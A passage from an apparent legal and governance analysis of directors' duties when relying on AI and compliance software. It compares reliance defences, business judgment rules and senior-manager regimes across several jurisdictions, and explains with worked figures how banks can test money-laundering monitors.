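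Carla's vendor is a legal person and may well be an expert on its own software. It would satisfy the first row of the table in Australia and Delaware but not in Germany, because a vendor is not independent about its own product. *ISION* concerned legal advice, so it applies most directly to a promise that the tool satisfies the money-laundering rules. A German court would have to extend *ISION* to cover a claim about the tool's accuracy.

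### Grounds for thinking the source competent

Bell asks whether the "reliable and competent" delegate of section 190 must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both. The sensible answer seems to be both, because an investigator who is excellent at tracing money may be bad at telling whether a chatbot has invented a transaction. Bell thinks a director's belief in a person's competence under section 189 may also need to cover the responsible use of AI.

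Ben cannot form a view about this if he does not know that the officer used AI, and he would be unwise to assume that management never uses it. Bell cites a March 2025 survey by Britain's Institute of Directors in which 62.5% of business leaders said they used AI in some capacity at work. Bell therefore suggests a board policy requiring management to disclose whether it used AI in a report or recommendation, how it obtained and verified the information, and whether it considers the information reliable. This would take little effort, and a sentence on the first page naming the person who checked the figures would give Ben better grounds for trust than he has now.

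The vendor knows how its software works, so Carla has good grounds for trusting its letter on that subject. She has weak grounds for trusting it about this bank's customers, whom the vendor may know little about. A score of 95% on the vendor's own test data is little evidence of how the software will perform for furniture shops in a city the vendor has never studied. In Delaware, Carla must also show that someone chose the vendor with reasonable care. Langenbucher reports that courts review the choice of an outside expert strictly, without applying the business judgment rule. A bank that compared four products and spoke to the vendor's other customers could probably satisfy that test. Section 141(e) does not require the vendor to be independent, so Carla's defence is stronger in Delaware than in Germany.

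### What independent assessment involves

Bell doubts that a director can make an "independent assessment" of an AI system's advice if nobody knows what data the system used or how it reached its result. That worry is fair if assessing the advice means inspecting the system. But section 189 ties the assessment to the director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its operations, which suggests that the director need only compare the advice with what they already know.

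The German plausibility check is similar. Langenbucher writes that directors consider whether the expert's proposal fits their own market knowledge, experience and perhaps intuition. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice explained that directors need not repeat the legal analysis but must check whether the adviser had all the necessary information, used it, and answered without contradiction the questions that would occur to a layperson.

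This works quite well for Ben. He can notice that the report does not mention the rival bank his own bank bought in March, and ask whether the figures include its customers' payments. He can also ask why the fall began in a particular week. If he reads the report, asks questions like these and gets sensible answers, section 189 probably protects him even though the answers were wrong. Reading only the conclusion would not count as making an assessment.

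Carla should ask what the 95% is a percentage of, and how the vendor estimated the number of suspicious payments its tool missed. Anna could have spent five minutes comparing the totals with the same months of the previous year, which might have shown that there was no seasonal pattern. The comparison wouldn't have brought her within section 189, but it would have greatly improved her case under the general duty of care. Nyasulu and Olivier (2026), writing about South African law, suggest that directors consult professionals who can interpret AI-generated advice. If Anna had done so, she would have had a human adviser to rely on.

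Section 141(e) does not mention an assessment, but *Van Gorkom* distinguishes good-faith reliance from blind reliance, and Matera's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog applies the same distinction to AI. The reliance defence will still seldom decide a Delaware lawsuit over poor oversight, because the shareholders must prove bad faith anyway. Anna was careless, but she seems to have believed the chatbot.

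### Facts that end the right to rely

The right to rely lasts only while nothing makes reliance unreasonable. Under section 190, a director must believe "at all times" that the delegate will respect the duties that bind directors, so a satisfactory interview when the bank hired its compliance officer does not justify relying on that officer indefinitely. Under the *Bekier* test, a director loses the right to rely on information from management once there is any fact that would arouse suspicion.

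In this example the board already has such a suspicious fact, because alerts have fallen by a fifth. The directors need not distrust everyone as a result. Ben responded by reading an explanation of the fall, which is the usual form of inquiry. Carla's letter repeats a general claim about accuracy without addressing the fall, so it gives her little reason to stop asking. If an investigator had told any of them that foreign transfers were no longer producing alerts, none of them could safely have relied on reassurance that ignored this.

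Delaware's leading list of ways to overcome the protection directors get from relying on an expert comes from *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the severance pay of Disney's departing president. Shareholders can show, for instance, that the directors did not actually rely on the advice, did not act in good faith, or chose the expert carelessly. They can also show that the directors missed something so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said. Matera adds that formal reliance may give a board little protection if it adopts an AI system to monitor a critical risk, delegates all oversight of the system and never reconsiders whether its trust is reasonable.

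In *Bekier*, Lee wrote that non-executive directors cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter that is specifically the board's responsibility. Bell says it might be argued that a company's use of AI in making decisions is now such a matter. That would narrow the defence much further. The argument seems too strong for a single monitoring tool. Lee cleared Star's non-executive directors over money-laundering risk at a casino, and that risk was surely as important as the software used to detect it.

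### The business judgment rule and the adopted recommendation

The three directors may also argue that voting against an investigation was a business judgment. Australia's business judgment rule, in section 180(2), protects directors who decide in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell notes that, on current authority, the director must prove all of this. The State of Delaware describes its version of the rule as a set of presumptions in the directors' favour.

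In the Australian case *ASIC v Rich* (2009), Justice Robert Austin explained that the rule requires a director to make a conscious decision. In another Australian case, *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018), Justice Elliott held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, but not if there is "no arguable reasoning process to support it". Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could meet these requirements. The main reason, which Godwin gives, is that the rational belief must be the director's own. If Anna's only explanation is that the chatbot recommended the decision, she has given the court no reasoning of her own to consider.

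But a director can have good reasons for trusting a result that nobody can explain. Suppose the bank had used a forecasting model for five years, and each year it had predicted loan losses more accurately than the bank's analysts. A director who followed its forecast because of that record would have an arguable reasoning process, and arguably a better one than a director who followed a hunch. Langenbucher makes a related point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. A drug company's board can invest in research based on its predictions without knowing how it produced them, as long as the board considers how reliable they are, what checking them would cost, and what the company would lose if they were wrong. Bell's doubt is convincing in Anna's case because she has no reason to think that this chatbot is good at explaining falls in alerts, but it shouldn't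 become a rule against opaque systems.

Langenbucher also argues that boards deserve less deference when the issue is legal compliance. Suppose a bank installs an opaque system that decides who gets a loan. The board may weigh the cost of the system and the risk that borrowers will not repay, but it must not estimate the probability that the system illegally discriminates against women, compare the likely fines with the profit, and go ahead. Langenbucher therefore sorts decisions by how much discretion the law gives the board and how much of the work the board hands to others. A compliance decision that rests almost entirely on an opaque prediction gets the strictest review.

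This argument is persuasive when directors deliberately risk breaking the law, but it fits Delaware's oversight cases less well. Directors who carelessly failed to notice a compliance problem have usually escaped liability there, as AmSouth's did in *Stone*. The strict review would be more likely in Germany, where directors must prove that they took care.

### Could directors have to use AI?

Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that directors may also get into trouble for using AI too little. AI can find useful information in more data than people could ever read, so as it becomes cheaper and more accurate, a decision made without it may no longer count as the informed decision that the business judgment rule protects. They predict that the law will come to include a duty to use AI, which they call the "AI judgment rule", but they do not cite a court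 that has imposed one.

Their evidence that AI improves business decisions is too weak to support their argument. They report that Coca-Cola credited data-driven marketing with a 189% increase in sales. An increase that large would have nearly tripled Coca-Cola's total sales, which did not happen, so the figure must describe something much smaller, such as a campaign. A successful advertisement also does not show that a board was uninformed without AI.

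The argument is stronger for monitoring. Helleringer and Möslein suggest that courts may come to expect AI in the reporting systems that *Caremark* requires, for example to predict where employees are likely to break the law. If a bank's competitors used a well-tested system that caught twice as much money laundering at the same cost, the bank's directors would need a good reason to keep their old system. But that would follow from the ordinary duty of care, without a special rule about AI.

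Helleringer and Möslein also say that a board need not exhaust every source of information and may weigh the cost of getting more. Predictions are useful when the past resembles the future, but much less so in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis. For hiring executives, they cite research in which 70% of the variation in later performance remained unexplained. They also cite studies in which people were bad at combining AI advice with their own reasoning and tended to rely completely on the AI, especially for questions involving many numbers. The duty to consult AI that they propose could therefore produce more directors like Anna, a problem they would address through training.

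Bell accepts part of the argument. When a decision involves analysing large volumes of data, directors who want the rule's protection may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable AI programs to support or check their view. But Bell thinks requiring boards to search the whole "universe" of digital information may be too prescriptive, since they often have to decide quickly. The core question is whether the board has "sufficient and reliable information to make an informed decision".

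Bell's test is better because it applies equally to information from AI and from any other source. Anna used AI and still lacked reliable information. A director could have obtained it without AI by telephoning the head of investigations and learning that one type of transfer had stopped producing alerts. The test can also become more demanding as tools improve. If only software could find the broken feed, a board that refused to use software might not have sufficient information.

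### A technology judgment rule

In *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule* (Packin, 2018), the section headed "technology judgment rule" mostly warns that automated compliance can get in the way of good judgment. The phrase suggests that if the law protects business judgments, it might also protect companies that rely in good faith on compliance technology, but the section does not set out such a defence.

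Packin draws on the law professor Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that programmers change the law when they turn it into code. Regulators may deliberately choose a broad principle, which programmers then replace with a fixed rule. At the invented bank, a duty to look for suspicious payments might become a search for clusters of cash deposits under $10,000. Programmers make such choices in private, and the bank's managers may not fully understand them. Any defence would have to exclude technology that companies sometimes build to frustrate regulators, which Packin calls "anti-RegTech" (RegTech is technology for complying with regulation).

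If a legislature nevertheless created the defence, it might ask only whether the company honestly believed that its tool worked. A small bank might keep an outdated system because it fears blame if a new one fails, and this defence would remove that fear. But it would also reward ignorance. A bank that tested its tool and found that it missed 40% of cases could no longer honestly believe that it worked well, so it would lose protection it could have kept by skipping the test and believing the vendor's letter.

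A better version would protect a company only if it had tested the tool independently for the job in question, repeated the test when conditions changed, and acted on the results. This would be closer to section 189, which requires an independent assessment, than to a new kind of immunity. Carla could not claim this protection on the vendor's letter alone. A bank that found the 40% failure rate and promptly began repairing the tool could claim it, even if some criminal money got through before the repair was finished.

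## Listing the tools and naming the people who answer for them

A bank's testers cannot test a tool they don't know the bank has. The first practical step is therefore an inventory of every tool that makes decisions, makes recommendations, or filters what people at the company see. It should include ordinary software as well as AI. A spreadsheet that removes every transfer under $1,000 from an investigator's screen can hide a good deal of money laundering, and staff who are asked to list only "AI" will leave it out.

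The list will probably be longer than the directors expect. In a 2024 review of AI at 23 licensed financial firms, ASIC counted 624 uses, or about 27 per firm, including some still in development. Purchase records show the tools that a company pays for separately, but not the spreadsheet, the chatbot that an employee uses on a free account, or the complaint-ranking feature that arrived in an update to the customer-service software. To find those, someone has to ask staff in each department what they use in their daily work and where it came from.

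### What each entry needs

Each entry should give the tool's purpose, the legal duty it serves, its data sources, its vendor, its last validation (a test by people who did not build it), its owner, and the person who can switch it off. For the invented bank's payment-monitoring tool, an entry from September 2026 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores every payment and cash deposit for signs of money laundering and raises an alert at 70 points or more. Cannot block a payment. |
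| Legal duty | Reporting suspicious activity under the Bank Secrecy Act |
| Data sources | Core banking system and customer files. Does not yet receive payments by customers of the rival that the bank bought in March 2026. |
| Vendor | Outside supplier; version 8.2, in use since 14 May 2026. The bank sets the threshold. |
| Last validation | 3 February 2026, by the bank's model-testing team, on version 8.1. No test of foreign transfers. |
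| Owner | Maria Lopes, chief compliance officer |
| Who can switch it off | Tom Reid, head of payment operations, or the duty manager at night. While it is off, investigators check all foreign transfers above $5,000 by hand. |

A director with no technical training could see from this table that the last validation came before both the software update and the purchase of the rival, so nobody has tested the tool as the bank now uses it. The row on data sources is useful because it includes the data the tool does not receive, which people tend to leave out.

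At Knight Capital, an American broker, a faulty update on 1 August 2012 made trading software send out millions of unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. A company with a tool that can lose money that fast needs someone who can stop it at once without calling a meeting. When a bank switches off a payment monitor, however, the alerts stop but the payments continue, so the last row has to cover what the bank will do in the meantime.

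### Which tools the board should see

A bank with sixty entries in its list of tools should send its directors only the most important ones. To choose them, it should ask what would happen if a tool failed and nobody noticed for a year. The board should see the entry if the bank would break a law on which its licence depends, or if many customers would lose money. Price is a poor guide, because a free filter can hide as much as an expensive one. Draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published in November 2025 propose a similar ranking, by an AI system's impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, advise firms to map where their AI acts autonomously and to decide which uses most need oversight.

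By these standards, the payment monitor obviously belongs on the board's list, and a program that drafts marketing emails probably doesn't. Companies are most likely to misjudge the complaint filter, because it doesn't seem to decide anything. It sorts letters into "urgent" and "routine", and managers read the urgent ones. But if it keeps marking complaints about an illegal fee as routine, the bank goes on charging the fee and the directors never see the evidence.

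The bank should also sort its inventory by vendor. Kirk and colleagues report a concern in the Mills Review, a British study of AI in retail finance, that many firms depend on the same AI systems and could run into trouble together. Similarly, within one company, twelve tools too minor to be reported to the board individually might all run on one supplier's model and could all fail on the same day.

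Someone who owns none of the tools, such as the head of internal audit, should make the final selection, because an owner has a motive to think that the board needn't spend time on his or her tool.

### Britain's senior managers

Naming an owner in the inventory is only an internal arrangement unless the law attaches consequences to it, as it does in British finance. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most of the sector by 2019. Senior managers need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

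The regime has no dedicated post for AI, so responsibility is likely to fall on the manager in charge of operations and technology. British banks must also have a money laundering reporting officer, who is a senior manager too. With a payment monitor, the operations chief runs the software and the reporting officer depends on its alerts, so each may believe that the other answers for it. The bank should record in the inventory which of them answers for the monitor, and make sure that both managers' statements agree with that entry.

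The inventory also needs to be more current than the regulator's file. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had up to six months to report changes to these statements, according to the *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. If a senior manager leaves, the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, and anyone standing in meanwhile must follow the same conduct rules. The FCA planned to consult on a second set of changes later in 2026, so firms should check the current rules before relying on these periods.

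A named manager can be fined personally after a system fails, as happened at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its services from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the IT business of TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the platform and would run it. Online, telephone and mobile banking began to fail almost at once, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling (*Final Notice*, 2023).

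Abarca and another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules, with Abarca responsible for the relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to say it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on qualified assurances from SABIS's own suppliers. Abarca wrote one paragraph for the memorandum that recommended going ahead, saying he was satisfied that TSB could rely on the letter. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems in earlier, smaller stages of the move.

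The PRA penalised Abarca for relying too much on a letter that consisted partly of good intentions, rather than for the outage itself. The same reasoning would apply if the owner of a payment monitor accepted a vendor's statement that an update was ready. The owner should at least ask which tests the vendor has finished and show the board any caveats.

British regulators have chosen to apply these rules to AI instead of writing special ones. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October and gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the law firm Latham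 & Watkins, advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with these examples. That would be difficult without an inventory of those uses.

On 24 November the FCA added a statement on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that when a firm uses them, its obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. It is still unclear how much checking is enough. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported Rundle's complaint that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. For now, the TSB notice is probably a better guide to "reasonable steps" because it describes what a particular manager failed to do.

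### Accountable people in Australia and Singapore

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since 15 March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since 15 March 2025. It lists responsibilities that a firm must assign to a senior executive, and for a bank these include managing the anti-money-laundering function. A tool that monitors payments for money laundering is therefore some executive's responsibility, whether or not the bank classifies it as AI.

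These executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law, including safeguards against inappropriate delegation. An executive who let a vendor choose the alert threshold and never reviewed it would struggle to show they had taken such steps. Regulators can disqualify executives who fail in these duties, and their employer must reduce their bonuses, but the regime does not impose fines on them for the failure alone. ASIC's 2024 review treated existing duties as applying to AI as they do to any other technology.

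Singapore relies more on guidelines. Since September 2021 the Monetary Authority has expected financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Its November 2025 draft guidelines on AI would also have firms keep an inventory of the AI they use, and would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the details may have changed since.

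### Signing for a system

Two American rules go further and require someone to certify that a system complies. One is Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules, which has applied since 1 January 2017 to banks and money transmitters with a New York licence. By 15 April each year, each firm must file a board resolution or a finding by one or more senior officers about its transaction monitoring. The signers state that they have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the system complies and that, to the best of their knowledge, it does.

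Compliance includes identifying every data source, checking that the data arrive complete and accurate, testing the system end to end, and paying for qualified staff. If the invented bank held a New York licence, its broken feed would make the certificate wrong. The signer could defend the signature if they had asked for evidence that all types of transfer were reaching the tool, but could hardly claim to have taken all necessary steps if they had asked for no evidence.

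The first draft of Part 504, published in 2015, would have made the chief compliance officer or an equivalent sign the certificate, under threat of criminal penalties if it was incorrect. The final rule dropped that threat and let the board sign instead. This was an improvement, because the board controls the budget and can act on what it learns.

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must review its trading controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Knight Capital was subject to this rule when its software malfunctioned. In 2013 the SEC fined the company $12 million but did not fine the chief executive.

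A certificate is useful mainly because the signer asks questions before signing it. If the chief executive asks a manager for a letter, the manager asks a team leader, and the team leader asks the vendor, the certificate is much less useful, and the signer ends up with something rather like the letter from SABIS.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on deployers, meaning companies that use an AI system under their own authority, though Montagnani and Passador point out that it does not regulate boards directly. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

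The original Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026, but later amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and choosing job applicants. A company should confirm the date in the consolidated text. The hypothetical bank's payment monitor probably falls outside Article 26, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud, and the annex has no entry for monitoring by banks. Article 26 probably covers the bank's system for approving loans to individuals.

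Article 26 is less demanding than the British regime in that the company need not name the overseer to a regulator, and any fine falls on the company. But it is more explicit about the competence and authority the overseer must have. A bank that gave the job to a trainee who could not stop the system would break the rule even if the system worked perfectly.

### Too few people to read the alerts

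Australian law can also make a company liable for failing to give its staff adequate resources. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, Derrington (2026) ordered the fixed-income broker to pay A$2.5 million for cybersecurity failures that lasted more than four years. In May 2023, intruders took about 385 gigabytes of data, including clients' personal information.

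FIIG had bought a suitable program for detecting intrusions on its computers, but it had installed the program on only some machines and let it fall more than two versions behind. Nobody checked the alerts every day, and nobody adjusted the settings to suppress alerts about harmless activity. The chief operating officer had operational responsibility for IT security. FIIG employed between nine and 14 IT staff, but they lacked the necessary security skills, and their other duties left them too little time.

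Justice Derrington found FIIG in breach because it failed to provide adequate technology, people and money, and failed to carry out controls that its own policies required. The judge did not treat the theft as proof of a breach, since a company with good defences can still suffer an attack. Adequate security would have cost about A$1.2 million over the period. FIIG instead paid the penalty, plus A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs and about A$1.5 million to clean up after the attack. The court also ordered a review by an outside expert. The chief executive must then make reasonable enquiries and attest that FIIG has carried out the expert's recommendations.

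FIIG admitted the breaches, so the court did not have to decide how many trained people would have been enough. The licence duties on resources and risk systems also do not apply to Australian banks in the same form, because the prudential regulator supervises those matters. But many compliance departments would recognise the facts. A bank that buys a good payment monitor but has only three investigators to read 4,000 alerts a month has much the same problem.

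### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

One objection to naming a single person is that large failures have many causes, and the name gives the company someone to blame. Executives also complain that they may have to answer for AI they don't fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to have some understanding of the AI.

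The TSB case gives the objection some support. The direct causes of the outage were mostly problems with configuration, capacity and coding, and SABIS was responsible for building and testing the platform. The board had approved the revised plan, and the programme soon fell behind it. But TSB did not escape punishment by blaming Abarca. According to the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA had already fined the bank £48.65 million, almost 600 times what he paid. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the PRA made direct findings about Abarca's conduct. The firm also asks whether regulators might later hold senior managers liable for their subordinates' failings. If they did, the objection would be much stronger.

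Making a whole committee responsible for the payment monitor is also unfair, though less visibly. The compliance officer and the technology chief can each assume that the other is watching the data feed, and blame may then fall on whichever investigator closed the wrong alert. Naming an owner in advance at least gives that person a reason to ask questions and a chance to refuse the job.

The assignment is fair only if Maria Lopes, the invented bank's chief compliance officer, has the authority to change the alert threshold, delay a vendor's update, and have the tool switched off even if the head of sales objects. If a technology executive can overrule her on any of these, that executive should answer for the decision. She also needs a budget that covers an independent test each year and enough trained investigators to read the alerts. A manager whose pay depends on cutting costs should not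 be able to reduce that budget without the board's knowledge.

The person who answers for a tool needs information she cannot produce herself. The contract should require the vendor to hand over test results and warn her before it changes the software. The technology department should tell her about every change to the data feeds, and the team buying another bank should tell her before the purchase goes through. She also needs to be able to speak to the board without going through the chief executive, who may have rejected her last request.

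Before naming her in the inventory, the bank could ask whether she could prevent the tool's most likely failure with her current powers and budget. If not, it should give her more authority or money, or name someone more senior. If she asks for $300,000 to repair the feed and the directors refuse, the minutes should record the request, the reasons for the refusal and the names of those who voted to refuse.

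## Testing a compliance tool before and during use

After the vendor's update in May 2026, the invented bank's February validation described a program it no longer used.

An update leaves a date in the inventory, but many other changes that affect how well a tool works don't. Customers may start paying by phone instead of by card, and launderers may give up cash. A government can impose sanctions on a country overnight, making it a crime to send payments that were lawful the day before. An engineer who shortens a name field from 40 characters to 25 may cut off surnames that a sanctions filter needs. The vendor may have built its product on another company's AI model, which that company can change without telling the vendor or the bank. An approval is therefore evidence of how the tool performed when it was tested, and becomes weaker evidence of how it performs now as the months pass.

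### What supervisors and prosecutors expect

Until April 2026, the usual reference on model risk for American banks was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2 and dated 17 April, replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. A vendor who promises that its product "meets SR 11-7" is therefore citing withdrawn guidance.

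Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. It then compares the model's output with what happened, and keeps monitoring the model as the bank's products, clients and markets change. This applies to a vendor's model too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that urgently needs an unvalidated model should tell the people relying on the model about its limits and consider restricting its use. The Federal Reserve puts more weight on how rigorous the testers are than on where they sit in the organisation, but it still wants them independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

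The regulators wrote that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, though they may act if badly managed models lead to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes software that only applies fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as a filter that looks for clusters of cash deposits under $10,000. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, such as one that investigates alerts, because they are too new. The regulators said they would ask banks for information about AI, but this was still only a plan in July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management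 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Directors would be unwise to treat these gaps as permission. A simple filter can miss as much money laundering as a complicated model, and the Bank Secrecy Act applies whatever software the bank uses.

Britain's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), took effect on 17 May 2024 and sets out five principles. Three concern testing. As the National Law Review summarises them, banks should test models regularly and fix the weaknesses they find, have independent people validate the models on a continuing basis, and have a policy for models that underperform. But the Authority limited the final version to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller banks.

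Part 504, the New York rule that requires a yearly certificate, is binding. According to Recor (2021), in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, a bank must test its monitoring program end to end both before and after installing it. Where relevant, the test covers governance, the logic of the detection rules, validation of the model, and the program's input and output. It also covers data mapping (which field in one system feeds which field in another) and transaction coding (the labels that distinguish, say, a wire from a cash deposit). Under the text on Justia, the bank must also review and update the program at intervals based on its risks. Part 504 has similar rules for sanctions filters, which compare names with lists of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2016), banks must keep analysing whether the name-matching technology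 still suits their risks.

Companies outside banking may have to answer to prosecutors. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions that federal prosecutors can draw on when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They may ask how the company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data models, how it manages the quality of its data, whether it tests that AI works as intended, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions by AI. The Criminal Division does not use the questions as a checklist, and it accepts that one crime does not prove that a compliance programme failed. Still, a company that has never measured recall will have no good answer to a question that has been public since 2024. The DOJ adopted a new enforcement policy in March 2026, but according to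 the law firm Paul, Weiss, it still expects effective, risk-based compliance programmes.

### What a count of alerts hides

Suppose the bank's monitor scores 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are suspicious. It catches 80% of the suspicious payments and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. Then launderers change their methods, and the share of suspicious payments it catches falls to 50%.

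| | Recall of 80% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious payments flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Innocent payments flagged (2% of 999,000) | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alerts | 20,780 | 20,480 |
| Precision | 3.85% | 2.44% |
| Suspicious payments missed | 200 | 500 |

The bank now misses two and a half times as many suspicious payments, yet alerts have fallen by only 1.4%, because nearly all of them are false alarms, which continue as before. A director would expect a bigger change between a 31-day month and a 30-day one. The example shows why Matera lists unexplained stability in alert rates among the signs that a monitoring system may be malfunctioning.

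If a data feed breaks and foreign transfers stop reaching the tool, the false alarms about them stop too, and the total number of alerts may fall by a fifth. The alert count is therefore some use for noticing a broken feed, but almost none for noticing that criminals have changed their methods.

The number of alerts that lead to a report is a better measure. If investigators recognised every true case, a fall in recall from 80% to 50% would reduce this number from 800 to 500, which is hard to overlook. But it could also fall because there was less crime that month, or because tired investigators closed too many alerts. And if crime doubled while recall fell to 50%, the number would rise to 1,000, and the bank might think the tool was working better.

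In real life, nobody hands the bank the figure of 1,000. The bank sees its alerts and has to estimate what it missed.

### Before the tool goes live

Testers should start with the data, because even a perfect model cannot flag a payment it never receives. For each type of payment, they compare the number and value in the core banking system with what reached the monitor. If a bank handles a million payments a month and all 12,000 of its foreign transfers go missing, the overall count is short by only 1.2%, which someone may put down to timing, but the separate count for foreign transfers is zero.

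Even when the totals match, every payment may arrive with one field blank, such as the destination country or the age of the sender's account. Testers should count blank and impossible values in each field the tool depends on, and follow a few dozen payments from the branch or the app through to the score. This work is tedious but needs no knowledge of AI, and it would have revealed the broken feed at the invented bank within a day.

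Next they run the tool on past cases whose answers the bank already knows. The vendor should not have used these cases to build or adjust the tool, and they should preferably be more recent than the ones it did use, since a model can do well on old data by fitting its quirks. The sample must also include plenty of innocent payments to show how often the tool flags them wrongly, because a tool that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

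Testing a new compliance tool on past cases makes it look better than it is. Suppose a bank has 400 old cases that ended in a report, and the new tool flags 380 of them, or 95%. Most of those cases are on file only because the old system flagged them, so the test mainly shows that the new tool can find what the old one found. Suppose also that 40 of the 400 came to light in some other way, such as through a police inquiry or a suspicious clerk, and the tool flags only 22 of those, or 55%. This second figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but it is a much better guide to how well the tool will detect crimes that the old system missed.

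The third comparison is with people. Prosecutors may ask a company, "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" A recall of 80% is disappointing if experienced investigators would find 95% of the same cases, but impressive if they would find 60%. To measure this baseline, the bank can give investigators a mixed set of cases without showing them the tool's scores. It can also run the old and new systems side by side for a couple of months and examine the cases on which they disagree.

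Comparing the tool's decisions with those of staff works particularly well for a complaint filter. Staff could read 500 letters that the filter marked "routine" and pick out any they would have marked "urgent". If they pick out 30, and 25 of those concern the same fee, the result suggests a problem with the fee as well as the filter. Two people should read each letter independently, because people disagree too. If they differ on 8% of the letters and the filter differs from them on 9%, it is performing about as well as another reviewer would. Agreement with staff is still weaker evidence than agreement with a known correct answer, since a tool trained on the staff's past decisions will tend to repeat their mistakes.

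### Looking for what the tool missed

Once the tool is in use, the obvious place to look for missed cases is just below the bank's alert threshold of 70 points. Suppose 20,000 payments a month score between 60 and 69, and half of the 200 missed cases are among them, or one in every 200 payments. If investigators review 600 of these payments at random, they will find three missed cases on average and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The bank can then estimate what it would gain by lowering the threshold to 60.

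The other 100 missed cases scored less than 60, some of them perhaps close to zero because the tool lacked a crucial piece of data. The bank could look for these by sampling at random from all unflagged payments, but suspicious payments are so rare that it would have to review a very large sample. At a recall of 80%, there are 200 missed cases among 979,220 unflagged payments, or about one in 4,900. If *p* is the share of unflagged payments that are suspicious, the chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, or roughly 14,700 payments. At a recall of 50%, missed cases are more common and about 5,900 payments are enough.

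Finding one case does not tell the bank much, though. If it reviews 5,900 unflagged payments every month, it will find an average of 1.2 missed cases a month when recall is 80%, and 3 when recall is 50%. A month in which investigators find exactly two tells the bank almost nothing about which recall is correct, because that result has about a 22% chance in either case. Estimating the number of missed cases even to within half of the true figure would take around 75,000 reviews if recall is 80%.

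Testing with seeded cases is much cheaper. Testers invent suspicious payments, put them through the system, and count how many the tool flags. They know the right answers because they made up the cases. For example, they could open a test account and copy the furniture shop's cash deposits and foreign payment. For a sanctions filter, they could take names from the official list and misspell them or swap the first name and surname.

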